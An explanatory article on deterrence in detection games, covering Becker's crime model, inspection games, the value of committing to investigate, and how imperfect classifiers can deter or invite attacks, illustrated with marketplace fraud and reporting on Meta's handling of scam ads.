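# Does Catching Attacks Deter Later Ones? Deterrence in Detection Games

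## What deterrence means in a detection game

A detection game models a contest between a defender who runs a detector and an attacker who decides whether, how often and in what form to attack. The defender may be an email provider with a spam filter, a bank with a fraud model or a tax office that audits returns. An attack is a single item or act that the detector is meant to catch, such as one spam message or one fraudulent payment. Deterrence here means that attackers make fewer attempts because they expect the defender to catch some of them.

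Suppose a fraudster on an online marketplace advertises a phone that does not exist and keeps the buyer's money. To filter out such listings, the platform runs a classifier, a program that scores how likely each new listing is to be fraudulent and flags those that score above a threshold. The platform then removes the flagged listings. The detection rate, P_D, is the share of fraudulent listings that the classifier flags, and the false alarm rate, P_F, is the share of honest listings that it flags. Some honest listings look odd and some fraudulent ones look ordinary, so lowering the threshold raises both rates, and the platform catches more fraud but also removes more honest listings.

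Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has set one such threshold very high. It bans an advertiser only when its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more, according to internal documents that Reuters described in November 2025, in articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. If those probabilities are accurate, at most one banned advertiser in twenty is honest. But the high threshold also lets many advertisers whom the same systems flag as suspicious keep advertising.

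*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (2020) models the contest as a formal game. The defender picks a classifier whose false alarm rate stays within a set limit. The attacker observes that choice, picks an action, and collects a reward only if the action goes undetected. The defender therefore looks for the classifier that minimizes the value of the attacker's best action.

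A better detector can help the defender in two ways. Suppose fraudsters post 1,000 listings a month and the platform catches 70% of them, so 300 reach buyers. If the platform raises the detection rate to 90% and the fraudsters carry on as before, only 100 reach buyers. That reduction is the detection effect, the benefit of catching a larger share of attacks while attack volume (the number of attempts, caught or not) stays fixed. The deterrence effect is the change in attack volume when attackers respond to the risk of being caught. If the fraudsters cut back to 600 listings, only 60 reach buyers, but attack volume may not fall.

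### When an attack pays

The usual account of the attacker's choice comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. He wrote that expected utility as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment and U the offender's utility function. For someone who cares only about the average outcome in money, the expression shrinks to Y − pf.

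The same calculation applies to the marketplace. Let μ be what an undetected fraudulent listing earns, and β what the fraudster loses if the platform catches it, including both the forfeited gain and any sanction. If the platform catches the listing with probability p, it is worth μ − pβ on average, so the fraudster posts it if μ exceeds pβ. If μ is $200 and β is $500, posting loses money on average once p exceeds 40%. In the simplest case p equals the detection rate, but in practice the decision depends on the fraudster's estimate of p, which can differ from the true rate and can change with experience.

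Becker's comparison with other uses of one's time matters more than the formula alone suggests. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a lender whose applicants can either fake a feature or improve it honestly. In its worked example, acceptance adds 1 to the applicant's payoff, misreporting assets subtracts 0.2, earning a real credential subtracts 0.6, and being caught faking subtracts 2 (the lost acceptance plus a penalty). Before counting the risk of being caught, faking is worth 0.4 more than the honest route, so the lender deters it once the probability of catching a fake, p, reaches 20% and the expected loss, 2p, reaches 0.4. Without the honest route, the applicant's only alternative is rejection, so faking is worth 0.8 more than giving up and the lender needs p = 40%. By the same logic, a fraudster who could make a living selling real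 phones is easier to deter than one with no other trade.

### Blocking without a sanction

Many detectors only block attacks. The platform deletes the listing, and the fraudster loses only the $200 the listing might have earned. Then β equals μ, and the condition for attacking becomes μ > pμ, which holds for every p below 1. Even if the detector catches 99 listings in 100, posting is still worthwhile because getting caught carries no further penalty.

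A cost per attempt changes this. If every listing costs k in labour, fees or fresh accounts, the fraudster stops once (1 − p)μ falls below k. With k at $10 and μ at $200, that happens when p passes 95%. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) derives an equivalent condition for break-ins to computer systems. A rational attacker doesn't attack when even the largest effort the prize could justify would bring less than one successful breach on average. The paper calls the defensive spending needed to reach this point the "Price of Deterrence", and it depends on how vulnerable the system was initially. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), a study of classifiers that may decline to decide a case, likewise finds that declining can deter manipulation only when manipulation is costly enough.

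Meta has tried raising the cost directly by making advertisers pay more to win its ad auctions if it suspects them of fraud but is less than 95% certain. These surcharges are called "penalty bids" in the documents. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that testing in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't establish that scammers were deterred. They may have given up on ads that were no longer profitable, or they may have bid as before and lost more auctions, so that fewer users saw their ads.

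Sanctions are the other way to deter attacks, but they must be imposed on a person, and a detector often identifies only an item. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) analyzes a case in which a firm considers flooding a competitor's website with traffic until it fails. Experts put the chance of exposing the attacker at 0.2% per attempt. The losses on exposure include €550,000 in reputation, €30,000 in legal costs and €350,000 in indemnities and penalties. These total €930,000, but because exposure is so unlikely, they reduce the expected value of an attempt by only €1,860.

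On a platform the usual sanction is a ban, which costs the attacker only the price of a new account. A Reuters investigation carried in Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) found that a banned advertiser can sign up again. When a Reuters reporter bought access to Meta ad accounts through resellers, each cost $30 or less to set up. If the fraudster loses only $30 from a ban, β in the marketplace example is $230 and, ignoring k, the fraudster keeps posting until p reaches about 87%.

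### Certainty and severity

Only the product pβ enters the rule, so doubling the chance of a catch deters as well as doubling its consequences. Becker showed that this equivalence holds only for offenders who are neutral to risk. Those who like risk respond more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment f, and those who dislike risk respond more to f. He also noted that if offenders are neutral, society does best with a tiny p and an enormous f, because catching people costs money. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti have to cap the penalty in their model to rule this out. Platforms already face a cap, because they can do little worse to a seller than close the account and withhold money.

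In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes from reviews of the research that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Becker had taken a similar belief among judges as a sign that offenders like risk. A simpler explanation, given in the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a bulletin that draws on Nagin's work, is that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, and a penalty they have not heard of cannot influence them. Nagin's finding applies only loosely to classifiers, because an arrest puts the offender in the hands of the police, whereas someone whose listing is deleted may lose only a few minutes.

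Criminologists also distinguish between specific and general deterrence. Specific deterrence acts on the person caught, as when a fraudster posts fewer listings after one is removed. General deterrence acts on other people, who hold back because they hear of the catch or know the policy. In the simple rule above, deterrence depends only on the known risk, so losing one more listing doesn't change the behavior of a fraudster who already knew p. Specific deterrence therefore requires something more, such as a revised belief about p or a heavier penalty for repeat offenders. Harsher punishment alone may not be enough. According to the Office of Justice Programs, the institute's parent agency, more severe punishments do not "chasten" the people who undergo them.

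### What attackers do instead of stopping

When p rises, some attackers stop and others attack less, dropping only the listings that earned little. Both responses are deterrence, but other responses can look the same to the platform.

One is evasion, changing the form of an attack so that the detector misses it. The fraudster rewrites the text, uses new photographs, or moves from phones to concert tickets. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) deals with people who fool biometric sensors, for instance with an artificial fingerprint, and assumes that a rational attacker uses whichever form has the lowest detection rate. For such an attacker, the p in the rule is that lowest rate, which can stay the same even when a platform raises its average detection rate. The defender cannot measure the rate for forms nobody has yet seen. The paper's rough estimate is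 the worst result obtained when each known form is left out of training in turn. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) shows that in equilibrium the chance of detection never falls as the reward from a form of attack rises, since attackers would otherwise switch to the most rewarding form.

Displacement moves attacks to another target, place or time. According to the story in Interaksyon, scam ads in Taiwan fell after it required platforms to verify every advertiser, but Meta's analysts found the blocked ads running more often in other countries. Scammers did not have to react, because they had chosen several markets at once and Meta's system sent the ads to those that remained.

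A ban can also stop attackers without deterring them, which is called incapacitation. Becker noted that replacing fines with imprisonment likewise lowers the number of offences, at least temporarily, because prisoners cannot commit them. The effect of a ban lasts until the attacker returns under a new name or someone else takes their place. In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of the company's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%, with new agencies placing many of the ads. That looks like replacement, but the attacker's rule also predicts a rebound if the crackdown had deterred people, because the risk fell when the team was disbanded.

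Finally, attackers may respond to better detection by attacking more. Consider a fraudster who needs 100 listings to reach buyers, perhaps to pay off a debt. On average this takes 100/(1 − p) attempts, which is 333 at p = 0.7 and 1,000 at p = 0.9. The platform's catches rise from 233 to 900, but 100 frauds still reach buyers. The deterrence effect is negative here and cancels the whole detection effect. If each attempt costs $10 and the 100 successful listings bring in $20,000, the fraudster still profits at p = 0.9, where the attempts cost $10,000. At p = 0.96 the same target would take 2,500 attempts and cost $25,000, so the fraudster gives up. As the platform improves its detector, this fraudster's attack volume rises until p passes 0.95 and then drops to zero.

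### Reading the number of catches

The platform sees what it catches, and that number is the product of attack volume and the detection rate. One figure cannot fix two unknowns. Suppose the monthly catch in the marketplace falls from 700 to 350:

| | Fraudulent listings posted | Detection rate | Caught | Reach buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 300 |
| After, if half the attempts stop | 500 | 70% | 350 | 150 |
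| After, if attackers evade | 1,000 | 35% | 350 | 650 |

The evidence is identical in the two cases, even though deterrence has halved the harm in one and evasion has more than doubled it in the other. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024), a study motivated by health insurance fraud, similarly proves that without strong assumptions, an analyst cannot recover from observed data how strongly each agent is deterred from gaming a payment model. The data do yield a lower bound and a ranking of the agents, which can be used to direct audits to the worst offenders.

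To tell deterrence from evasion, the platform needs an estimate of what it misses, for instance from a hand check of a random sample of the listings it let through. The sample has to be random. In Japan, regulators were searching Meta's public ad database to test how well the company tackled scams. Meta's staff found the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched for in the database to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The searches soon turned up fewer than 100 such ads in a week, then none for four days, and a prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Meta's spokesman said the deletions were real and removed the ads from the whole platform. That is true of the ads those searches found, but the searches could not reveal how many others were running.

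## Theory: inspection games and the power to commit

In Becker's account, an offender weighs a gain against a given probability of punishment. But the defender chooses that probability, and investigations cost money. A marketplace that expects hardly any fraud has little reason to pay people to look for it, and fraudsters who understand this can take advantage. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and an inspectee decides whether to break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. Its applications now include auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

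### The two-by-two game

In the simplest version, a platform faces a user who either attacks or stays honest. The platform either investigates the user, at a cost c, or does nothing. An attack causes damage d. An investigation always detects an attack and recovers a fraction φ of the damage, and it never accuses an honest user. As before, an undetected attack earns the attacker μ, and detection takes away β.

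| | User attacks | User stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| Platform investigates | Platform: −c − (1 − φ)d; user: μ − β | Platform: −c; user: 0 |
| Platform does nothing | Platform: −d; user: μ | Platform: 0; user: 0 |

Suppose φd exceeds c, so investigating an attacker is worth the expense, and β exceeds μ, so a user who expects an investigation stays honest. Then no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the platform always investigates, the user stays honest, and the platform could save money by doing nothing. If it does nothing, the user attacks, and the platform would do better to investigate. The only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is mixed. Each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

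Let p be the probability that the platform investigates and q the probability that the user attacks. The user's expected payoff is μ − pβ from attacking and 0 from honesty, so the user is indifferent when p = μ/β. The platform's expected loss is c + q(1 − φ)d if it investigates and qd if it does nothing, and these are equal when q = c/(φd). Each player's payoffs therefore determine how often the other player investigates or attacks.

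When φ = 1, d = 10, c = 1 and μ/β = 0.5, the platform investigates 50% of users, and 10% of users attack. Investigations cost 0.5 per user on average. Half the attacks go uninvestigated, which adds 0.5 per user, so the platform's expected loss is 1 per user.

Suppose the platform doubles β by imposing a heavier sanction. It then investigates 25% of users, but 10% still attack. The platform spends 0.25 less per user on investigations and loses 0.25 more to attacks it doesn't investigate, so its expected loss is still 1. If the cost of an investigation is halved instead, the platform still investigates half its users, but the attack rate falls to 5% and the expected loss to 0.5.

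### Do penalties reduce attacks?

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to argue, in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), that Becker's approach commits the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" of treating a rational opponent as part of nature. The chance of meeting a police patrol depends on whether people speed, while the chance of rain doesn't depend on what people do. In the equilibrium of his game between police and drivers, a higher fine makes the police enforce the limit less often and leaves the frequency of speeding unchanged. Tsebelis (1990) made this claim the title of a later paper, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. Rewarding lawful behavior has the same effects as raising the fine. By this logic, a fraudster who gains the option of selling real phones would attack as often as before, while the platform would investigate less.

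He accepted that a higher fine would reduce speeding at first. But once the police noticed, they would cut back their patrols, and speeding would rise back to its old rate. He also argued that the same equilibrium holds without sophisticated strategy, if drivers and police simply switch to whatever has been working better for them. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same conclusion in a model where both sides have incomplete information and in another with more than two strategies.

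His empirical support was weaker. He cited a 1978 review in which Nagin found the evidence insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime, and he acknowledged that this supported his theory only indirectly. Researchers could also have failed to find an effect because it was small or because offenders didn't know the penalties. Experimenters have since tested the theory more directly in the laboratory by examining whether inspectors check less when penalties rise.

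Weissing and Ostrom (1991) judged that Tsebelis's broader criticism of decision theory still held after the many commentaries on it. The specific claim about penalties is less secure, because it depends on every investigation costing the same. Suppose instead that each additional investigation costs more because investigators become scarcer. The last investigation costs 1 when the platform checks 50% of its users, but only 0.5 when it checks 25%. If β doubles, the platform again cuts investigation to 25%. At that level, an attack rate of 5% is enough to justify the last investigation, so the heavier penalty halves the attack rate.

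Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, use a model with rising enforcement costs to dispute Tsebelis's result. The offender chooses the seriousness of the offence, from 0 to 1, and the enforcer chooses the probability of detection. In their numerical example, the offender chooses 0.73 and the enforcer 0.40. Doubling the sanction in their equations lowers these values to about 0.59 and 0.34. When they make the cost of detection proportional to its probability, the sanction has no effect on the offence, as in Tsebelis's result. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly the cost of enforcement rises as detection becomes more likely.

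Penalties also matter when the defender has limited capacity. Suppose the platform in the worked example can investigate at most 30% of its users. That is below the 50% needed to make attacking unprofitable, so everyone attacks. Doubling β lowers the required rate to 25%, which is within the platform's capacity, and attacks fall from 100% to 10%. Tsebelis allows for another exception when offenders can choose among several crimes. A change in penalties can then alter which crimes they commit.

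### Committing to investigate

The platform can do better if it fixes its investigation rate in advance and users believe it will keep to that rate. If it investigates 51% of users, an attack loses money on average and nobody attacks. The platform pays 0.51 per user for investigations and suffers no damage, so its loss falls by about half.

| | Users investigated | Users attacking | Expected loss per user |
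|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 50% | 10% | 1 |
| No commitment, β doubled | 25% | 10% | 1 |
| No commitment, c halved | 50% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Commitment | Just over 50% | 0% | About 0.5 |
| Commitment, β doubled | Just over 25% | 0% | About 0.25 |

Commitment eliminates attacks while hardly changing the investigation rate. Without it, the platform investigates only if enough users attack to make investigating worthwhile, so there is no equilibrium without attacks. A platform bound by its own policy investigates even when no one attacks. With commitment, heavier penalties also help, because they let the platform deter everyone with fewer investigations.

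This arrangement is called inspector leadership. Michael Maschler introduced it to inspection games in 1966, and von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) sets out the general argument. The inspector commits to inspecting with the same probability as in the mixed equilibrium, and the inspectee responds by acting legally. At that probability, the inspectee is indifferent between acting legally and violating. Maschler assumed that the inspectee would then choose the action the inspector preferred, and noted that if this assumption failed, the inspector could inspect slightly more often and get almost the same result.

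Tsebelis thought his conclusion also held when the police move first. If they enforced the law more often than in the mixed equilibrium, he argued, the public would stop offending and the police would then want to relax. But police who can relax have not committed to a rate. If they are bound to the higher rate they announced, the public's best response is to obey.

Commitment requires a good estimate of μ/β. If the platform in the worked example commits to investigating 49% of cases, every user attacks. The platform recovers the damage in the cases it investigates but loses 10 in each of the others, for an average loss of 5.59. If it commits to 60%, it loses only 0.60, so a platform unsure of its attackers' payoffs should err on the high side. With a mixed population of users, attacks would fall more gradually as the investigation rate rose, since some users would give up at lower rates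 than others.

Keeping the commitment is harder than announcing it, because once nobody attacks, every investigation costs 1 and recovers nothing. A manager reviewing last month's results would see that the team investigated half the users and found no fraud, and could save 0.5 per user by disbanding it. The saving would last only until users noticed. If users expect the platform to disband the team, the announcement doesn't deter them in the first place.

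Leshem and Tabbach suggest that an enforcer can bind itself through employment contracts that are expensive to break or through irreversible investment in detection equipment. An automated detector may provide some of the same commitment, because running it on one more item costs little once the platform has built it. The platform is still tempted to cut back wherever people must review the detector's output. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that decides with a verifiable probability whether to inspect. Users need to be able to verify that probability because someone who escapes investigation cannot otherwise tell whether he was lucky or the platform has lowered the rate.

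Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, lists legal enforcement, political pressure and reputation among the factors that determine whether a regulator can keep its promises. He also notes that courts find it especially hard to verify breaches of promises that involve chance. In his model, a regulator sets pollution standards for a firm whose technology it can learn only by inspecting. If the regulator can commit to standards but not to inspections, it can still make some inspections credible by setting a standard so strict that an uninspected firm would refuse to operate. The regulator then gets nothing if it skips the inspection. Similarly, a marketplace could keep certain listings offline until it reviews them, so that it earns no fee if it skips the review.

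*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book on data verification, motivates the approach by observing that inspectees act legally in the vast majority of cases. That is consistent with inspectors having committed themselves but doesn't prove it, because the mixed equilibrium also produces few violations when damage is large relative to the cost of inspection. If d were 1,000 instead of 10 in the worked example, only 0.1% of users would attack even without commitment.

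### A limited number of inspections

In many settings the inspector has to spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer period. Melvin Dresher studied this problem for arms control in 1962, and von Stengel generalizes his model. The simplest case has two periods, one inspection and an inspectee who intends to violate once. The inspectee can see whether the inspector has used the inspection. A successful violation earns the inspectee 1 at the inspector's expense, and a caught violation costs him b = 1, which the inspector gains. The inspector's payoffs depend on what both do in the first period:

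| | Inspectee acts legally | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The top-left payoff is −1 because the inspector has used the only inspection, so the inspectee is free to violate in the second period. If the inspector waits and the inspectee acts legally, the payoff is 0 because the inspector can still inspect in the second period, which deters the inspectee from violating.

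If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p, his expected payoff is −p against legal behavior and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against a violation. These are equal at p = 1/3. The same calculation for the inspectee gives a 1/3 probability of violating in the first period, and the value of the game to the inspector is −1/3.

For n periods and m inspections, with m smaller than n, von Stengel finds that the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability

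p = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i)bᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m,

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With two periods, one inspection and b = 1, this gives 1/3 again. If b = 0, so that a catch ends the game without further penalty, p is simply m/n.

The formula does not depend on how many violations the inspectee intends, so an inspector can follow the best strategy without knowing whether earlier violations succeeded. A platform that sees only the attacks it catches can do the same. Von Stengel shows that the result holds only if the penalty for each caught violation is proportional to what that violation would have earned.

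Commitment doesn't improve the inspector's payoff in this first version, because the inspector gains as much from a catch as the inspectee loses. Von Stengel therefore follows Maschler in treating a caught violation as a loss for both sides, since inspections have failed to prevent it. Suppose the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from a successful one. Without commitment, the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, but the inspectee now violates in that period with probability 2/3. Over the two periods, a violation occurs with probability 7/9, and the inspector's expected payoff is −2/3.

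If the inspector commits to the same inspection probability, the inspectee acts legally in the first period. He violates in the second only if the inspector has already used the inspection, which happens one time in three, so the inspector's expected payoff rises to −1/3. Von Stengel proves more generally that when the inspector can commit, the inspectee acts legally while any inspections remain and starts violating when they run out. A heavier penalty makes the inspections last longer. If the penalty b rises from 1 to 4, the inspector needs to inspect in the first period only one time in six, and the chance of a violation falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

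### When the offender moves first

Commitment can also be a disadvantage. Leshem and Tabbach consider an enforcer who sees an offence before deciding how hard to investigate it. An environmental agency, for example, can see the size of an oil spill before it looks for the polluter. If the agency commits to investigating every spill equally hard, it deters polluters but spends too much on small spills. If it waits, it can match its effort to the damage, and polluters have a reason to keep spills small enough to avoid a thorough investigation.

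In the numerical example introduced above, the enforcer does better by waiting:

| | Seriousness of offence | Probability of detection | Enforcer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0.73 | 0.40 | About 0.57 |
| Enforcer commits first | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Offender moves first | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.4 |

Commitment produces the least serious offence, but the extra enforcement costs more than the additional deterrence is worth. The enforcer does better under either arrangement than when it chooses at the same time as the offender.

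Whether to commit depends partly on the sanction. Leshem and Tabbach find that commitment is better only if the sanction exceeds a quarter of the offender's gain. They assume that the gain is proportional to the offence, that the cost of enforcement rises with the square of the detection probability, and that detection undoes all the harm. With a weak sanction, a committed enforcer must maintain a very high detection rate. In the marketplace example, a fraudster earns $200 and loses a $30 account when banned, so the sanction is well below the $50 threshold. Under the same assumptions, the platform would do better to wait and respond to the size of the fraud.

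If the cost of enforcement is proportional to the detection probability, waiting loses its advantage. The offender commits an offence just small enough that investigating it isn't worthwhile. With c = 1, φ = 1 and maximum damage of 10, the offence is 10% of full size and the enforcer loses 1, the same as in the two-by-two game without commitment. The enforcer could reduce this loss by committing first.

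These comparisons assume that the enforcer can commit only to a single level of investigation for all offences. A promise to investigate fully whenever an offence occurs, and spend nothing otherwise, would deter everyone at no cost. Leshem and Tabbach exclude such a promise because it would be costly to establish and unlikely to be believed.

Waiting also works only if the enforcer can see the offence. A marketplace can see fraud when buyers complain that their phones never arrived, and can then decide how much effort to put into finding the seller. When a fraudulent listing passes for an honest one and the buyer has not yet complained, the platform has nothing to respond to, so the fraudster has no reason to hold back.

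## Theory: when an imperfect classifier deters and when it invites attacks

In the two-by-two game, the platform had to decide whom to investigate without any sign of who had attacked. A classifier flags some users as suspicious, so the platform can focus its investigations on them. This can cut attacks sharply, but under some conditions a classifier that flags most attackers leads to more attacks than having no classifier.

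Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, modeled software that monitors a company's network and alerts staff to activity that looks like an attack. They showed that a firm benefits from the software only if its detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on what attackers gain and lose. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, added a firewall to the model and derived the attack rates when the detection rate is above or below that value.

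### From alarms to attack rates

The detector flags an attacker with probability P_D and an honest user with probability P_F. The platform uses flags only to decide whom to investigate, at cost c per investigation. An investigation always reveals the truth, so honest users never lose anything. The platform fixes the detector's settings first. It then chooses whom to investigate while users, who know the settings, choose whether to attack.

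An undetected attack still earns μ and detection still takes away β, so users are indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the platform investigates attackers with probability μ/β. The detector changes how the platform reaches that probability.

If P_D is at least μ/β, investigating flagged users is enough. The platform investigates each of them with probability μ/(βP_D) and ignores everyone else. It is willing to randomize in this way only if investigating a flagged user just pays for itself. When a share q of users attack, flagged attackers make up qP_D of all users and flagged honest users make up (1 − q)P_F, so the condition is

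φd · qP_D / (qP_D + (1 − q)P_F) = c, which gives q = cP_F / (φdP_D − c(P_D − P_F)).

If P_D is below μ/β, attacking remains profitable even when the platform investigates every flagged user. The platform therefore has to investigate some unflagged users too, each with probability (μ/β − P_D)/(1 − P_D). Now investigating an unflagged user must just pay for itself:

φd · q(1 − P_D) / (q(1 − P_D) + (1 − q)(1 − P_F)) = c, which gives q = c(1 − P_F) / (φd(1 − P_D) + c(P_D − P_F)).

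Suppose, as before, that d = 10, φ = 1 and c = 1, and that the detector flags 80% of attackers and 5% of honest users. The same detector has opposite effects on two populations of attackers:

| | Users attacking | Users investigated | Expected loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ/β = 0.5, no detector | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| μ/β = 0.5, detector | 0.7% | 3.4% | 0.07 |
| μ/β = 0.9, no detector | 10% | 90% | 1 |
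| μ/β = 0.9, detector | 34.5% | 65% | 1 |

The attackers' payoffs determine which formula for q applies but appear in neither. Tsebelis's claim that penalties leave the attack rate unchanged therefore holds unless a change in penalties moves the game across the critical value. If the platform in the last row doubles β, μ/β falls to 0.45, and the attack rate falls from 34.5% to 0.7%.

### Why the second detector raises attacks

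When μ/β is 0.9, the platform has to catch 90% of attackers to make attacking unprofitable, but the detector flags only 80%. The platform can make up the difference by investigating half of the unflagged users. Before the platform had the detector, one user in ten was an attacker, just enough to make an investigation worthwhile. Because the detector flags most attackers, only 2.3% of unflagged users would be attackers at the old attack rate, so investigating one of them would cost 1 and recover about 0.23 on average.

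The platform therefore stops investigating unflagged users. An attacker now faces an 80% chance of being caught, which is too low to deter him. Attacks increase until attackers again make up 10% of the unflagged group and the platform is willing to investigate it. That happens when 34.5% of all users attack.

Below the critical value, improving the detector increases attacks, because it leaves fewer attackers in the unflagged group. If P_D rises from 0.8 to 0.89, the share of users who attack rises to 49%. At 0.91, the platform no longer needs to investigate unflagged users, and the share drops to 0.6%. Reducing false alarms also increases attacks slightly below the critical value. With no false alarms and P_D at 0.8, 35.7% of users attack. Above the critical value, reducing false alarms lowers attacks sharply. When μ/β is 0.5, cutting P_F from 5% to 1% reduces attacks from 0.7% to 0.14%.

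The platform can also get past the critical value by lowering the threshold. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu relate the detection rate P_D to the false alarm rate P_F by the curve P_D = P_Fʳ, where a smaller r means a better detector. The detector in the example lies on the curve with r ≈ 0.0745, which also allows a 90% detection rate with a 24% false alarm rate. At that setting, attacks fall from 34.5% to 2.9%. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu show that the best setting in their model is exactly P_D = μ/β, because a higher detection rate adds false alarms and isn't needed for deterrence.

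On the marketplace where a ban costs a fraudster only a $30 account, the critical value is about 0.87, so a detector that flags 80% of fraud is not enough to deter fraudsters.

### What commitment changes

Attacks rise because the platform is unwilling to keep investigating people who are probably honest. Suppose it can commit to investigating every flagged user and slightly more than half of the others. Attackers then expect to be caught more than 90% of the time, so nobody attacks. Since all users are then honest, the detector flags only 5% of them, and the platform investigates about 52.5% in total, at a cost of 0.525 per user. Without a detector, it would have to commit to investigating 90% of users, at a cost of 0.9 per user. The detector therefore saves the platform money if it can commit, even though the same detector invites attacks if it cannot. More generally, extra information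 cannot hurt a platform that can commit, because the platform could commit to ignoring it.

Whether a commitment deters attacks depends on what the platform promises. If it promises to investigate every flagged user and nobody else, attackers face only an 80% chance of being investigated, and all of them attack. The platform then investigates 80% of users and misses the other 20%, for a loss of 2.8 per user, nearly three times what it would lose without any commitment. To deter these attackers, the platform has to promise random checks on users its detector has cleared.

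The rise in attacks also depends on how many users the platform could investigate without a detector. In the example, it could investigate 90% of them by hand. If it can investigate at most 70%, without a detector it cannot deter anyone whose μ/β is 0.9, and every user attacks. With the detector, an attack rate of 34.5% becomes sustainable, because the platform needs to investigate only 65% of users. The detector can then reduce attacks even though it falls short of the critical value. This isn't guaranteed, because if everyone attacks, the investigators catch only 70% of them and attacking remains profitable.

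### The detection effect and the deterrence effect

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu divide a detector's value into two parts. They first let the firm change its investigations while users attack as often as before, and call the firm's gain the detection effect. They then let users respond, and call the additional gain or loss the deterrence effect. In the worked example, the two steps change the expected loss per user as follows:

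| | μ/β = 0.5 | μ/β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the detector | 1 | 1 |
| Loss with new investigations but the old attack rate | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Loss after attackers respond | 0.07 | 1 |
| Detection effect | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Deterrence effect | 0.51 | −0.34 |

The detection effect is positive in both cases because the detector lets the platform catch the same share of attackers, μ/β, with fewer investigations.

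When μ/β is 0.9, the additional attacks exactly cancel this saving, but only because the platform recovers all the damage from attacks it catches. If the damage is 20 and the platform recovers half of it when it catches an attack, φd is still 10 and the attack rates are unchanged, but the detector raises the loss per user from 2 to 4.45.

Cavusoglu and colleagues conclude from this pattern that a detector's positive value comes from increased deterrence and not from improved detection "per se". This is right about the sign, since the detection effect is always positive and only the deterrence effect determines whether the firm gains overall. It is less accurate about size, since the detection effect accounts for 45% of the detector's value in the first column. The split also depends on the order of the steps. If attackers respond first and the platform adjusts its investigations second, each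 effect contributes 0.47.

A firewall has no deterrence effect in the 2007 model. It turns away outside visitors who look suspicious, but those visitors lose nothing, so the attack rate among users who get in is the same as without a firewall. It helps the firm by keeping out people who would never bring it any business. A firewall and a detector that are each worth having alone can be worth less together. Once the detector deters attacks, the firm may profit from admitting every outsider, and the firewall then turns away good customers. The firm can fix this by relaxing the firewall. In a numerical example, the best firewall stops 55% of illegitimate outsiders when used alone and 49% with a well-configured detector behind it.

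The deterrence effect requires a penalty that the firm can impose. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu suggest that the difficulty of enforcing penalties may be one reason firms treat firewalls as essential and detection systems as optional. Their game also has only one round and one firm, so attackers cannot learn from experience or move to another target.

### When the innocent are punished too

An investigation clears honest users who were flagged by mistake. If the platform instead bans every flagged user without checking, honest users risk losing β as well. An attacker expects μ − P_Dβ and an honest user expects −P_Fβ, so attacking pays if

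μ > (P_D − P_F)β.

Deterrence depends only on the difference between the rates at which the detector flags fraudsters and honest sellers. If the penalty β is $500 and the detector flags 80% of fraudsters and 5% of honest sellers, the expected penalty is $400 for fraudsters and $25 for honest sellers. The incentive to stay honest is worth the difference, $375. If the platform lowers the threshold so that the detector flags 90% of fraudsters and 24% of honest sellers, the incentive shrinks to $330. The platform then catches a larger share of fraudsters but deters fewer sellers from fraud. If it flagged everyone, the incentive would be zero.

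The earlier advice reverses when flags lead straight to bans. Lowering the threshold until the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 24% of the innocent reduces attacks from 34.5% to 2.9% if investigations clear the innocent, but weakens deterrence if everyone flagged is banned. On that detector's curve, P_D − P_F never rises much above 0.75, so no threshold can deter attackers whose μ/β is 0.9.

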